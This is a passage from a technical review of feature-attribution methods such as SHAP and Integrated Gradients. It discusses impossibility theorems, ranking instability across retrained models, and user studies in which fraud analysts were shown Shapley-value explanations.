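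One possible cause of poor rankings is a mistake in how the two scores are combined. Leemann and colleagues multiply a word's value by the exponential of its importance, and say the product is proportional to the effect of slightly increasing the word's presence. The effect is actually proportional to exp(importance) × (value − F(t)). For "the" in "the perfect", the correct formula gives 1 × (1 − 2.2) = −1.2, while theirs gives +1.

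SLALOM also has a more basic limitation, because its output is a weighted average of word values and so always lies between the lowest and highest of them. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a double negative with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress." If "never" and "fails" are each negative alone, SLALOM must also score the pair as negative. It also ignores word order. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover the meaning of phrases.

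### Summarising a prediction and imitating a model

Shapley values do not require the model to be additive. In the review "perfect perfect", if BERT gives an empty review a score of 0, whichever "perfect" is added first raises the score by 2.5 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 1.25. These values sum to the review's score, but they don't show that the second "perfect" adds nothing once the first is there.

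We can imitate the model with these scores by starting at 0 and adding 1.25 for each word present. The last column below shows the additive model with the smallest squared error over all four versions of the review, counting each single-word version separately.

| Words kept | BERT | Shapley values used as a model | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Either one | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.875 |
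| Both | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.125 |

Both additive models give each word 1.25 and differ only in their starting point. The Shapley version is exact for the full and empty reviews but far off when only some of the words are present. The best fit is wrong in every case, including the full review we set out to explain, but its overall error is smaller. It accounts for 67% of the variation in BERT's scores, compared with 33% for the Shapley version.

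In this example, giving each word 1.25 divides the 2.5 correctly but poorly predicts the score after one word is removed. Other predictions are much closer to additive. For "worst perfect", the Shapley values are −2.55 and 2.55, and they predict the score to within 0.05 when either word is removed. Even where the theorem holds, it rules out only an additive formula that fits all texts, so a local explanation can still closely match the model on a particular text.

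The distinction also changes the meaning of another experiment by Leemann and colleagues. They computed SHAP values for repetitions of "perfect", whose true weight in the synthetic data was 1.5. For BERT and GPT-2, the values were too high in short texts and too low in long ones, which they present as a failure of additive explanations. But if a network returns 2.5 for any number of copies, the correct Shapley values are 2.5 for a single copy and 0.5 for each of five copies. SHAP described the network accurately, but the network had not learned the rule in the data.

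The result therefore undermines the use of additive attributions for transformers to predict the output after several words are removed, or to infer a rule about the world from the scores. It doesn't undermine the use of Shapley values to divide one output among the input words, and it doesn't make a ranking of those words wrong.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Kang and colleagues tested how well different explanations predict a language model's output after random sets of words are replaced with a filler token. The table shows the results for film reviews classified by DistilBERT, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. SPEX, their own method, scores groups of words as well as single words.

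| Words in review | SHAP | LIME | Banzhaf | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 64–127 | −1.17 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| 1,024–2,047 | −17.31 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The filler token kept the length constant, so these interactions exist even where the proof doesn't apply. Additive models still imitated this classifier fairly well. They did worse at imitating a version of Meta's Llama model that answered questions about sets of 8 to 15 sentences, where LIME scored 0.38 and SPEX 0.87.

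SHAP's very low scores can't be due to additivity alone, because LIME and Banzhaf also give one score per word. Kang and colleagues explain that Shapley values are designed to sum to the full output, not to predict other outputs. The test hides about half the words, so its inputs are far from both the full and the empty text. This favors Banzhaf values, which are the best additive fit for this kind of random hiding. Sampling error may also have lowered SHAP's scores on the longest reviews.

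Capturing interactions used to require tens of thousands of queries for each explanation. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut the number by a factor of about ten. The researchers found that when a large group of words has a strong joint effect, its smaller subgroups usually do too, so they fitted decision trees, which are good at finding such patterns. With more queries, their method kept improving while an additive model levelled off. They concede that interactions are harder for people to read. But a formula can convert their fitted model into Shapley or Banzhaf values, so a user can first imitate the original model with interactions and then summarise the result with one score per word.

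Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested every combination of up to eight words or word groups on models that choose between options supplied by the user. In four tests of an open model called Laya, single words and pairs accounted for a median of 86% to 93% of the variation in its scores. Forcing the model's final layers to be additive lowered accuracy by about 29 percentage points in Portuguese and 32 in English. Yet deleting words in order of their Shapley values weakened the decision faster than about 92% of all possible orders, and only one other method did as well. Single scores can therefore be useful for ranking words even when an additive model would be a bad replacement for the original.

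Researchers continue to develop and use single-score methods. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) measures how the model's response curves to capture interactions between tokens, but combines everything into one score per token. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, use Shapley values to measure how much six models rely on video when they answer multiple-choice questions about it. They treat each frame and each word as a feature, then add up the absolute scores for the video, the question and the answer options. On one dataset, FrozenBiLM, an early model, got 9% of its total from the video, 33% from the question and 58% from the answer options. Video contributed less than its equal share in five of the six models.

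This use only requires the attributions to summarize the model's behavior, not reproduce it, so the non-additivity result doesn't count against it. The percentages still need careful reading, because Pollard and Wray add absolute values. Two frames that push the answer in opposite directions both increase the video's share, even if their effects cancel.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness in a way that allows for these differences. An attribution is faithful only with respect to a stated set of changes to the input. It must predict the effects of those changes within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have prepared it for such inputs. Judged by the prediction condition alone, the Shapley values for "perfect perfect" are faithful to removing both words but not to removing only one.

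## Predicting what a model will do from its attributions

If an attribution is faithful only for a stated set of input changes, its users need to know which changes those are. Many users care about small changes. A rejected applicant wants to know whether saving a little more would help, and an engineer wants to know how sensor drift would affect the output. On this view, an attribution is correct if it lets someone predict how the model's output will respond to such a change.

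The difficulty arises even for models with one feature, such as f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x², compared at x = 1 with a baseline of 0.

| x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.1 |
| g(x) | 0 | 1 | 1.125 | 1 | 0.88 |

Both models return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But at x = 1, f is rising and g is falling. If x is an applicant's savings and the output is her credit score, saving a little more raises her score under f and lowers it under g, and she can't tell from the attribution which model the bank uses. The disputes over sharing rules and over conditional and interventional values don't matter here, because there is only one feature.

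### No better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Blair Bilodeau and three colleagues, posted December 2022, last revised January 2024) turns this kind of example into a general limit. It treats using an attribution as a hypothesis test. The user has a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near some input, such as whether the output rises with income, and answers it by looking at the attribution. Her sensitivity is the chance that she says yes when the true answer is yes, and her specificity is the chance that she says no when the true answer is no. Both are worst-case values over the models she might face.

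Someone who ignores the attribution and says yes with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a user who relies on a complete and linear explainer can do no better:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Both terms mean the same as in the earlier axioms, with linearity applied to the model itself. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

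The theorem has two conditions. First, the possible models must be flexible enough that their behaviour near the input doesn't determine their behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models don't. Second, the reference must lie at least partly outside the region the question is about.

The proof constructs two models with the same attributions and opposite answers. One model's output rises with income near the applicant, and the other's falls. The proof then adds to the second model a function of income alone that is zero near the applicant but not zero for some of the reference data. The answer stays the same because the model's behavior near the applicant doesn't change. But the reference value changes, and income's attribution changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. An added function of the right size gives income the same attribution in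 both models, and every other feature's attribution can be matched the same way. The user then sees identical attributions for both models, so if she answers yes with probability p, her sensitivity is at most p and her specificity is at most 1 − p.

This works because SHAP and Integrated Gradients give income all the credit for a function that depends only on income. Conditional Shapley values would spread some of that credit over correlated features. The published proofs cover only interventional SHAP, but the example of f and g applies to the conditional version too.

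The theorem concerns what a user cannot infer from a method that satisfies both completeness and linearity. Two later papers misreport it. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Another paper, discussed below, says it proves that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP and other methods satisfy both.

### How often the inference fails

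A worst-case bound leaves open how often users will go wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, in one setting, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. A toy example shows how such a figure can arise. The path from the baseline to the input is split into three equal stretches, and the output rises or falls by 1 at random over each. The attribution is the sum of the three changes, while the model's direction at the input is the sign of the last change. The two signs disagree when both earlier changes oppose the last, which happens a quarter of the time. With 101 stretches, they disagree 46% of the time.

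So the risk depends on how nonlinear the model is between the reference and the input. If it is nearly linear there, the attribution is a good guide to the slope, though the user still has to know the reference. For example, if the model is 3x and the reference is the average x, an applicant whose x is below average gets a negative attribution, even though raising x would raise her score.

Experiments on eight datasets indicated that trained networks are not always close to linear, which makes the theorem matter more in practice. The poster for *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* concludes that the limit applies to neural networks trained on real data. Its two example tasks are recourse, where the user asks how income affects the predicted probability of default, and finding spurious features, such as a watermark that an image classifier might rely on.

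For tasks like these, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. Two evaluations each of f and g, at 1 and 1.1, are enough to show that the output is higher at 1.1 for f and lower for g. To answer a question about a whole neighbourhood, the user has to draw many changed inputs at random and compare the outputs. They prove that this approach can reach any desired accuracy, and one of their examples needs about 20,000 evaluations. For comparison, an exact Shapley calculation with 14 features and a single baseline needs 16,384.

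### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask the more basic question of whether a user can learn anything at all from an explanation about the model's other predictions. They released the latest version of the paper on 30 November 2026.

They start with everything the user considers possible, for instance all decision trees. Once she sees the prediction for one input, she can discard the trees that would have predicted something else there. Call the remaining set F_predict. Once she also sees the explanation, she can discard the trees that would have produced a different explanation, which leaves F_explain. Now draw a random sample S of other inputs. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample, there is some chance that it rules out a list of predictions on S that was possible before:

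P( F_explain on S is strictly smaller than F_predict on S ) > 0

This requirement is weak, because an explanation meets it even if it restricts the model only in a tiny neighbourhood of the input, provided that a random input could fall there. It is still stricter than some notions of faithfulness, under which an explanation that simply repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful even though it rules out nothing.

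SHAP fails this test for decision trees of unlimited depth. Suppose the features are age and income, both recorded very precisely. An applicant's interventional SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for people with exactly her age or exactly her income. Nobody in a random sample will match her exactly on either. A deep enough tree can put each sampled person in a separate tiny leaf, give them any prediction, and offset the effect on the average elsewhere. Her SHAP values are therefore compatible with any list of predictions for the sampled people.

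The same holds for sums of single-feature trees, even though SHAP had almost no error on additive models in Carmichael and Scheirer's benchmark. A SHAP value for such a model gives only the height of the feature's curve at one point relative to its average, and the curve can take any shape at the other points in a finite sample. An attribution can therefore be exactly right by that benchmark's standard and still be uninformative about what the model will do.

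Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP remains uninformative for these models after any finite number of explained predictions, because a deep tree can match each explanation by changing its output in another small part of the input space.

Shallow trees are less flexible because a tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, so it can return at most 2ᴷ different values. Suppose the applicant knows that the tree has a single split, and SHAP gives income a non-zero value and age zero. The split must then be on income, so any two people with the same income get the same prediction. In a deep tree, age could get a zero because its effects cancel. For larger depths, the proof uses a sample with more points than the tree has leaves. A tree that needs all its leaves to fit the sample has none left for adjusting its SHAP values.

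This positive result covers any fixed depth, but a tree of depth 20 can have over a million leaves, and the proof then needs a sample of over a million points. In practice, an applicant may learn very little from knowing that the depth is at most 20.

The negative result assumes continuous features. If every feature is a yes or no, many people share the applicant's feature values, and her SHAP values do constrain their predictions. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP is also informative for models that are constant on each cell of a fixed grid. It stops being informative, at least for models with an average output of zero, if the two features are always equal. The data then lie on a diagonal, and changing a model's outputs on combinations that never occur can produce the required SHAP values. These combinations are the impossible inputs that Frye and colleagues objected to.

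The standard also requires certainty. A user who thinks wildly irregular trees are unlikely may reasonably learn something from a SHAP value even though she can't strictly rule anything out. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic arguments to future work and accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for debugging or exploring data. They are concerned about high-stakes uses. For example, a doctor may read SHAP values as a guide to what would happen if she treated the highlighted symptom, which is a claim about the model's predictions for patients other than this one.

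Some explanations pass the test even for unrestricted trees. One is the nearest input that gets a different decision, because everything closer must then get the same decision. Software usually searches for a nearby input without proving that it is the nearest, which loses this guarantee. Another is a rule that holds throughout a region, much like the sufficient sets of Huang and Marques-Silva. Attributions carry no such guarantee, so Günther and colleagues want providers to add information about how complex or stable the model is. Providers could put this information in *explanation cards*, a disclosure format proposed in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026).

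### Equally good models with opposite rankings

A third theorem, from May 2026, is easy to confuse with these. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider what happens when a developer trains the same kind of model again with a different random seed. They rank features by overall importance, such as the average absolute SHAP value, and ask for three things:

- The ranking is faithful: if one feature has a higher score than another in a model, it ranks higher.
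- The ranking is stable: it is the same for every model.
- The ranking is total: it puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

They call the last property completeness, but it has nothing to do with attributions that sum to the prediction.

In the proof, two equally good models rank two strongly correlated features in opposite orders. A total ranking must rank one of these features above the other. If the ranking is stable, it uses the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of the models.

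The models f = x₁ and h = x₂ illustrate this. If the two features have a correlation of 0.8 and predict the outcome equally well, neither model is better. The interventional scores at (1, 1) are (1, 0) for f and (0, 1) for h, and both are correct. The conditional scores are closer, at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), but the ranking of the features still reverses between the models. Caraker and colleagues likewise find that conditional SHAP does not avoid this when the features have equal causal effects.

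A survey of 77 public datasets found unstable rankings in 68% of them. The same paper derives rough formulas for how much more a model will use one of two similar features than the other. For boosted trees, which are trained one after another on the errors of the previous ones, the simplest formula predicts that at a correlation of 0.9 the trees will split on one feature 5.3 times as often as on the other. The measured ratio was 2.0 for trees with one split and 1.3 for trees of depth 3. The impossibility proof does not depend on these formulas.

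The proposed remedy, DASH, averages the absolute SHAP values over many separately trained models. With at least 25 models, fewer than 1% of comparisons flip, but interchangeable features come out tied. For f and h, the average is (0.5, 0.5).

Bilodeau and colleagues find models that share an attribution but behave differently. Caraker and colleagues find a separate problem, that attributions can differ between models even when the data are the same, and the remedy for one problem doesn't solve the other. Querying a model reveals how it behaves near an input, but the next model may still rank the features in a different order. Averaging attributions over 25 models doesn't reveal slopes, because if all 25 were identical to g, the average attribution at x = 1 would still be 1.

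Whether to explain one model or many depends on what the user wants to know. A scientist who wants to know which measurements matter should welcome the tie, since the data can't separate them. A rejected applicant wants to know why the model in use rejected her. Caraker and colleagues imagine a lender whose stated reason for a rejection switches between income and debt-to-income ratio when the model is retrained, and they compare the reason to a coin flip. But the lender's rule has changed along with the reason. If the model in use relies on income, a notice that calls the two features equally important misdescribes the applicant's decision. The instability is still worth disclosing, because she might reasonably object to a rule that depends on a random seed.

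### The reply that attributions divide a total

Defenders of SHAP can answer that attributions were never meant to predict the effect of small changes. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Shapley Values* describes the prediction as a "payout" to be distributed fairly among the features. For that purpose, 1 is the right answer for both f and g, because the feature accounts for the whole rise from 0 to 1 in each.

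The reply is right about the definition, and reversing the example strengthens it. Let k(x) = x² − x + 1. At x = 1, f and k both have a value of 1 and a slope of 1, so an explainer that reports slopes gives them the same attribution. But k also equals 1 at the baseline, x = 0, so the feature accounts for a rise of 1 in f and no rise in k. Neither the slope nor the total change is a good guide to the other. Similarly, suppose a score rises with income up to a cap, and an applicant's income is well above it. The slope is zero there, though income may account for most of her score. Integrated Gradients was designed partly for such cases.

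In a larger example from weather research, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a neural network to forecast the Lorenz system, a standard three-equation model of chaos. Because they knew the equations, they could calculate a reference for each explainer: what it would return if applied to the true system instead of the network. The explainers fell into three groups: plain gradients, methods that in effect multiply the gradient by the input, and methods with an explicit baseline, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Each group's scores for the network matched that group's own reference. But signed scores from the first two groups were almost uncorrelated with each other (−0.08 to 0.02), although they described the same network at the same points.

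Higgs and colleagues conclude that the methods answer different questions and that no single explanation is the true one. Each of their references was calculated with the formula of the group of methods it was meant to match, so the references can't show that any of the questions is useful. But they make it hard to argue that gradients and attributions are rival estimates of the same thing.

But the reply doesn't cover every use of attributions. Lenders offer them to applicants who want to know what to change, and if SHAP values don't show that, the lender needs to say so or use something else. Attributions can also fail to predict the effects of larger changes. In the review "perfect perfect", each word has a Shapley value of 1.25, but deleting one of them has no effect. Completeness guarantees only that attributions predict the effect of returning all the features to the reference at once,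 which the user could find by evaluating the model there.

One option is to keep dividing a total but choose a more useful one. When the question is how to get a different outcome, *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) proposes taking the change in output from the current input to the desired one and dividing it among the features. For a move from 1 to 1.1, this gives the feature 0.1 in f and −0.12 in g, so the attribution has the right sign in both. The theorem no longer applies because the reference now lies inside the region the user is asking about. However, the user has to specify the change, and the result holds only for that change.

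A local attribution can still fail to show which way the output will move. *VARSHAP* (2025) keeps the Shapley rule but replaces the value function with one based on how much the output varies when some features are perturbed. For small perturbations around x = 1, the outputs of f and g vary by almost the same amount, because their slopes of 1 and −1 differ only in sign. The scores would show that both models are sensitive to the feature, but the applicant still wouldn't know whether to save more.

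### What is left of a single target

These results don't favour any of the rival complete methods. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies to both SHAP and Integrated Gradients, so it gives no grounds for choosing between (3, 2, 0) and (5, 0, 0) for the maximum of three inputs. It also doesn't count against completeness as a rule for dividing a total, and the arguments for that rule from cases such as insurance premiums still hold.

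It does count against the hope that the right axioms would produce a general-purpose measure of contribution. A forum post on Integrated Gradients, *Interpretability*, observes that no attribution method has become the accepted winner because people disagree about the axioms. That disagreement doesn't matter in the example of f and g, where every complete method gives the same answer and the answer doesn't show which way the model's output will move. Even if Lundberg and Lee are right that Shapley values are the best way to divide a prediction among its features, a user with a different question would need another measure.

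Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that understanding a model is "not well defined without a concrete downstream task". Once the task is concrete, a developer may not need an attribution, because they can test the model directly. The applicant usually receives a list of numbers and has no access to the model, so she depends on the lender to have tested what she cares about. A lender that can run 20,000 evaluations would often help her more by reporting that another $1,000 in savings would lower her score than by reporting that her savings contributed 1.

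## Fraud analysts shown eight kinds of Shapley value

People who read attributions usually have a decision to make, and the choice of target may make no difference to them. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed people cases explained with eight kinds of Shapley value and, as a control, some cases with no explanation. Most of the team works at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. The 37 participants completed 3,735 reviews.

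The cases came from five datasets covering health risks in pregnancy, German loans, home-equity credit, incomes, and real card payments that might be fraudulent. Each dataset had two models, a logistic regression and a set of boosted trees.

### Eight definitions and one network design

All eight kinds use the Shapley sharing rule. They differ in the values they give to absent features. Four are familiar: a baseline of zeros, a baseline of each feature's average, the interventional version, and the conditional version, which the researchers estimated by favouring rows that resemble the case on the known features. The other four work as follows:

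- The uniform version draws values evenly from a fixed range and ignores the data.
- The joint-marginal version draws each absent feature from the data separately.
- The counterfactual version uses altered copies of the case that get a different prediction.
- The filtered conditional version uses cases whose scores fall in a chosen range, much as Merrick and Taly compared a rejected applicant only with accepted ones.

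Different definitions usually come with different software, and each program has its own errors. To avoid this, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues computed all eight in the same way, starting from a fact that Kernel SHAP also relies on. The Shapley values are the numbers φᵢ that minimise

Σ π(S) × [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ ]²

where the outer sum runs over sets of features, the inner one runs over the features in S, and the φᵢ must add up to the full change in output. The weights π(S) are largest for very small and very large sets. In the earlier loan example, debt alone raised the risk by 0.10, new accounts alone raised it by 0.04, and both together raised it by 0.30. The two numbers that sum to 0.30 and come closest to 0.10 and 0.04 are 0.18 and 0.12, which are the Shapley values.

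Kernel SHAP solves this problem from scratch for every case. The researchers instead trained a neural network to output a case's attributions directly, penalising it for the same squared gaps. The code in Feedzai's *SHAP Value Function Evaluation* repository uses the same network design and training method for all eight versions, but trains a separate network for each combination of dataset, model and value function.

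The networks learned some definitions better than others. The last column below shows how often a network's top feature matched the one from a Kernel SHAP calculation with many samples.

| Version | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Sparsity rank | Sensitivity rank | Top feature matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0.11 | 0.88 | 3.97 | 4.10 | 90% |
| Mean baseline | 0.19 | 0.83 | 4.39 | 5.21 | 83% |
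| Uniform | 0.15 | 0.76 | 5.25 | 2.81 | 86% |
| Interventional | 0.16 | 0.75 | 4.40 | 3.66 | 80% |
| Joint-marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 4.98 | 3.51 | 82% |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.77 | 5.68 | 4.73 | 63% |
| Counterfactual | 0.20 | 0.77 | 5.17 | 5.21 | 53% |
| Filtered conditional | 0.18 | 0.95 | 2.15 | 6.77 | 90% |

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that the versions differ because of their definitions, not the approximation. That is doubtful for the conditional and counterfactual versions, because the networks that approximated them had the largest errors overall. Participants therefore often saw a leading feature that a more careful calculation would have ranked lower.

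### The automatic measures

The deletion and insertion tests here track the model's uncertainty as features are removed or added back. Sparsity measures how concentrated an attribution is on a few features, and sensitivity measures how much the attribution changes, relative to the output, when the input changes slightly. The table gives average ranks for sparsity and sensitivity, where 1 is the sparsest or most stable of the eight.

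No version was best on every measure. The filtered conditional version was the sparsest and had the best insertion score, but it was also the least stable. The zero baseline had the best deletion score, as one would expect if the test also replaced deleted features with zeros. The deletion ranking is weak evidence, though, because the scores span only 0.09, while the reported variation for a single version ranges from 0.08 to 0.24.

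The researchers also found that the interventional and joint-marginal versions gave largely similar feature rankings. The zero baseline's rankings differed from both of these and from those of the conditional version, which spread credit more widely over correlated features.

### What the participants did

For each case, participants saw the model's score, its percentile, a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions, and short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". They could also look up the case's other features. They then chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

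The analysis adjusted for the dataset, the model, the difficulty of the case and the participant's experience. The results for accuracy, confidence and clarity are odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. The results for time are multipliers of the median review time. Clarity is compared with the average explanation, and the other measures are compared with no explanation. The brackets show approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

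| Version | Accuracy | Median time | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) | 1.16 (1.07–1.26) | 1.20 (0.94–1.53) | 0.57 (0.46–0.70) |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | 1.03 (0.95–1.11) | 1.49 (1.16–1.91) | 1.17 (0.93–1.48) |
| Uniform | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) | 1.11 (1.02–1.21) | 1.02 (0.79–1.31) | 0.79 (0.63–0.99) |
| Interventional | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.01 (0.93–1.09) | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) | 1.18 (0.94–1.49) |
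| Joint-marginal | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | 1.06 (0.97–1.16) | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) | 1.52 (1.19–1.94) |
| Conditional | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | 1.05 (0.97–1.13) | 1.58 (1.23–2.02) | 1.23 (0.98–1.54) |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) | 1.00 (0.92–1.08) | 1.55 (1.20–2.00) | 1.25 (0.97–1.61) |
| Filtered conditional | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | 1.04 (0.95–1.14) | 1.30 (1.02–1.65) | 0.68 (0.54–0.86) |

None of the eight versions detectably improved accuracy. None sped up the typical review either, and the zero baseline slowed it by about 16%.

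The accuracy intervals are wide. If participants were right 80% of the time without an explanation, the joint-marginal interval would span roughly 76% to 87%, and the interventional interval 68% to 81%. A fraud team would care about a gain or loss of that size. Assuming an even split, each of the nine conditions had only about 415 reviews. The interventional and joint-marginal versions rank features in much the same way, yet their accuracy estimates are quite different, at 0.76 and 1.19, so much of the variation in that column is probably noise.

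The evidence on confidence is stronger. All eight estimated odds ratios are above 1, but only four of the intervals exclude 1, so the paper's statement that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence" is slightly too strong. The conditional version had the largest effect, with an odds ratio of 1.58. If participants felt strongly confident in 40% of their decisions without an explanation, this would raise the share to 51%.

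### Is the extra confidence overconfidence?

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without enough checking. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is consistent with that bias, but it could also be harmless, since someone who is right 80% of the time and feels unsure could become more confident without being overconfident. Establishing automation bias would require evidence that participants followed wrong scores more often with an explanation than without one, or that their confidence rose on wrong decisions. The published results don't separate these cases from harmless gains in confidence.

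Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, because they revealed the AI's help in stages. Their 27 participants solved visual puzzles alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the image regions that had influenced the answer. Seeing the answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. After the explanation, accuracy was 48.8%, but average confidence had risen from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. Participants were still wrong more than half the time, so the added confidence is harder to justify.

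It doesn't happen with every task. On logic questions from a law school admission test, people who saw a language model's written explanation got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. The people who saw the explanation also corrected more of the model's mistakes. A bar chart of a fraud score gives an analyst much less to check than a written argument, which a reader can go through step by step.

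### Clear explanations and good scores

The three versions that participants found more confusing than average were also the ones that scored best on the automatic measures. The zero baseline was best on deletion, the filtered conditional version on insertion and sparsity, and the uniform version on stability. One possible reason is that zero can be an odd point of comparison. Comparing a patient's clinical measurements to zero makes little sense if no patient could have that value.

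The researchers also checked case by case whether the automatic measures predicted clarity or confidence, after adjusting for difficulty and experience. None was positively associated with either, and sparser attributions were associated with lower confidence. The researchers advise using such measures for debugging, not as substitutes for studies of people.

That advice seems right, but the measures were tested against how explanations felt to readers, not against accuracy. Testing them against accuracy would have shown little, since no version had a detectable effect on it. The display also limits what the sparsity result can mean. Participants saw four bars whether the full attribution was concentrated on two features or spread over fifty, so a sparser attribution did not give them less to read.

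Their advice on choosing a version is less well supported. They recommend the interventional, joint-marginal and conditional versions for clarity, but only the joint-marginal version's interval excludes 1. They also warn designers about the conditional version because it raises confidence.

### The tasks, the display and the score

Only five of the participants were professional fraud analysts, and most reviewers of each dataset reported no knowledge of its domain. The results therefore mainly describe people who know some machine learning judging unfamiliar cases. The professionals were no more accurate than the rest, but with so few of them the study could easily have missed a difference.

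Showing only four features also hides some differences between the eight versions. The card-payment data have 54 features, so two versions could differ on the other 50 and still produce the same chart. The four bars usually don't sum to the difference between the score and the reference value, so the study couldn't test whether completeness matters to readers.

Explanations may add little to what participants learn from the model's score. The odds of a correct decision fell to about a fifth for each unit of error in the score, by far the largest effect on accuracy in the study. Participants may have followed bad scores, or the cases that misled the model may have been hard for people too. Either way, participants have to judge whether a payment is fraudulent, and an attribution that explains why the score is high helps them do that only if it shows when to distrust the score.

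Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an ideal decision-maker who already has the features and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them, because it contains no further information about the case. Real people may still benefit if the explanation saves them effort or draws their attention to something they would have missed. How much they benefit depends on the person and the task as well as the explanation. The paper cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality.

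### Can usefulness be the ground truth?

An earlier fraud study, partly by the same researchers, suggests why an attribution isn't correct just because it helps people decide. Comparing how useful the eight versions are therefore can't replace the argument about axioms. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) gave three professional analysts 500 transactions in each of seven conditions. Two conditions used fake explanations, made of either randomly picked features or irrelevant ones such as the seconds in a timestamp.

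| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost to errors | Seconds per case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% |
| Data and model score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% |

None of the differences in lost revenue or accuracy between the real explanations and the score alone was statistically significant. The analysts felt less confident with the fake explanations than with the real ones, so they noticed something was wrong, but their decisions were about as good. By the standard of usefulness, random features would be as correct as SHAP. (The fake explanations came last in the experiment, when the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations, so the differences in speed are hard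 to interpret.)

Even fake explanations can make people more accurate. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Highlighting words chosen by LIME raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7, so some of the benefit apparently came from having any words highlighted.

Usefulness can also change even when the model and its attributions stay the same. Jesus and colleagues had previously run the fraud experiment with the same three analysts and found that explanations did improve accuracy. In that version, half the transactions were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the later one, and every mistake counted equally regardless of the money involved. Changing the mix of cases or how mistakes are weighted can reverse a finding about whether explanations are useful, but it doesn't affect whether a claim about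 how the model computed a particular score is true.

Usefulness is better suited to choosing among targets that are each correct for some question. The study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues gives designers a reason to avoid the zero baseline with readers like these analysts, who found it confusing and took longer with it. The conditional version raised confidence the most, but that is not a reason to prefer it. The study also doesn't settle the choice between interventional and conditional values, because nobody asked the participants a question to which the two give different answers.

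In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify a curve, using a heatmap that was supposed to highlight the part that mattered. The researchers knew which part that was and moved the highlighting off it by set amounts. People correctly predicted 69% of the AI's decisions with a fully correct heatmap, 62.5% when it covered 85% of the right area, 54% when it covered 70%, and 52.5% when it covered 55%. Guessing would give 50%. The drop from full correctness to 70% was 14.6 points, with a 95% interval from 7.0 to 22.2. The researchers call the first step down, to 85%, inconclusive because their data could not rule out a loss of more than 10 points. Correctness clearly mattered in this task, where people had to predict the AI's answer without seeing it.

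The same design could compare two value functions. For the model that returns x₁ and ignores a correlated x₂, one group could predict what happens when someone edits x₂ alone, and another could guess the output after learning only x₂. Interventional scores should help the first group and conditional scores the second. If neither group did better with the matching scores, the two value functions would still differ, but participants would not have learned the difference from the scores.

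## Proposals for stating what an attribution measures

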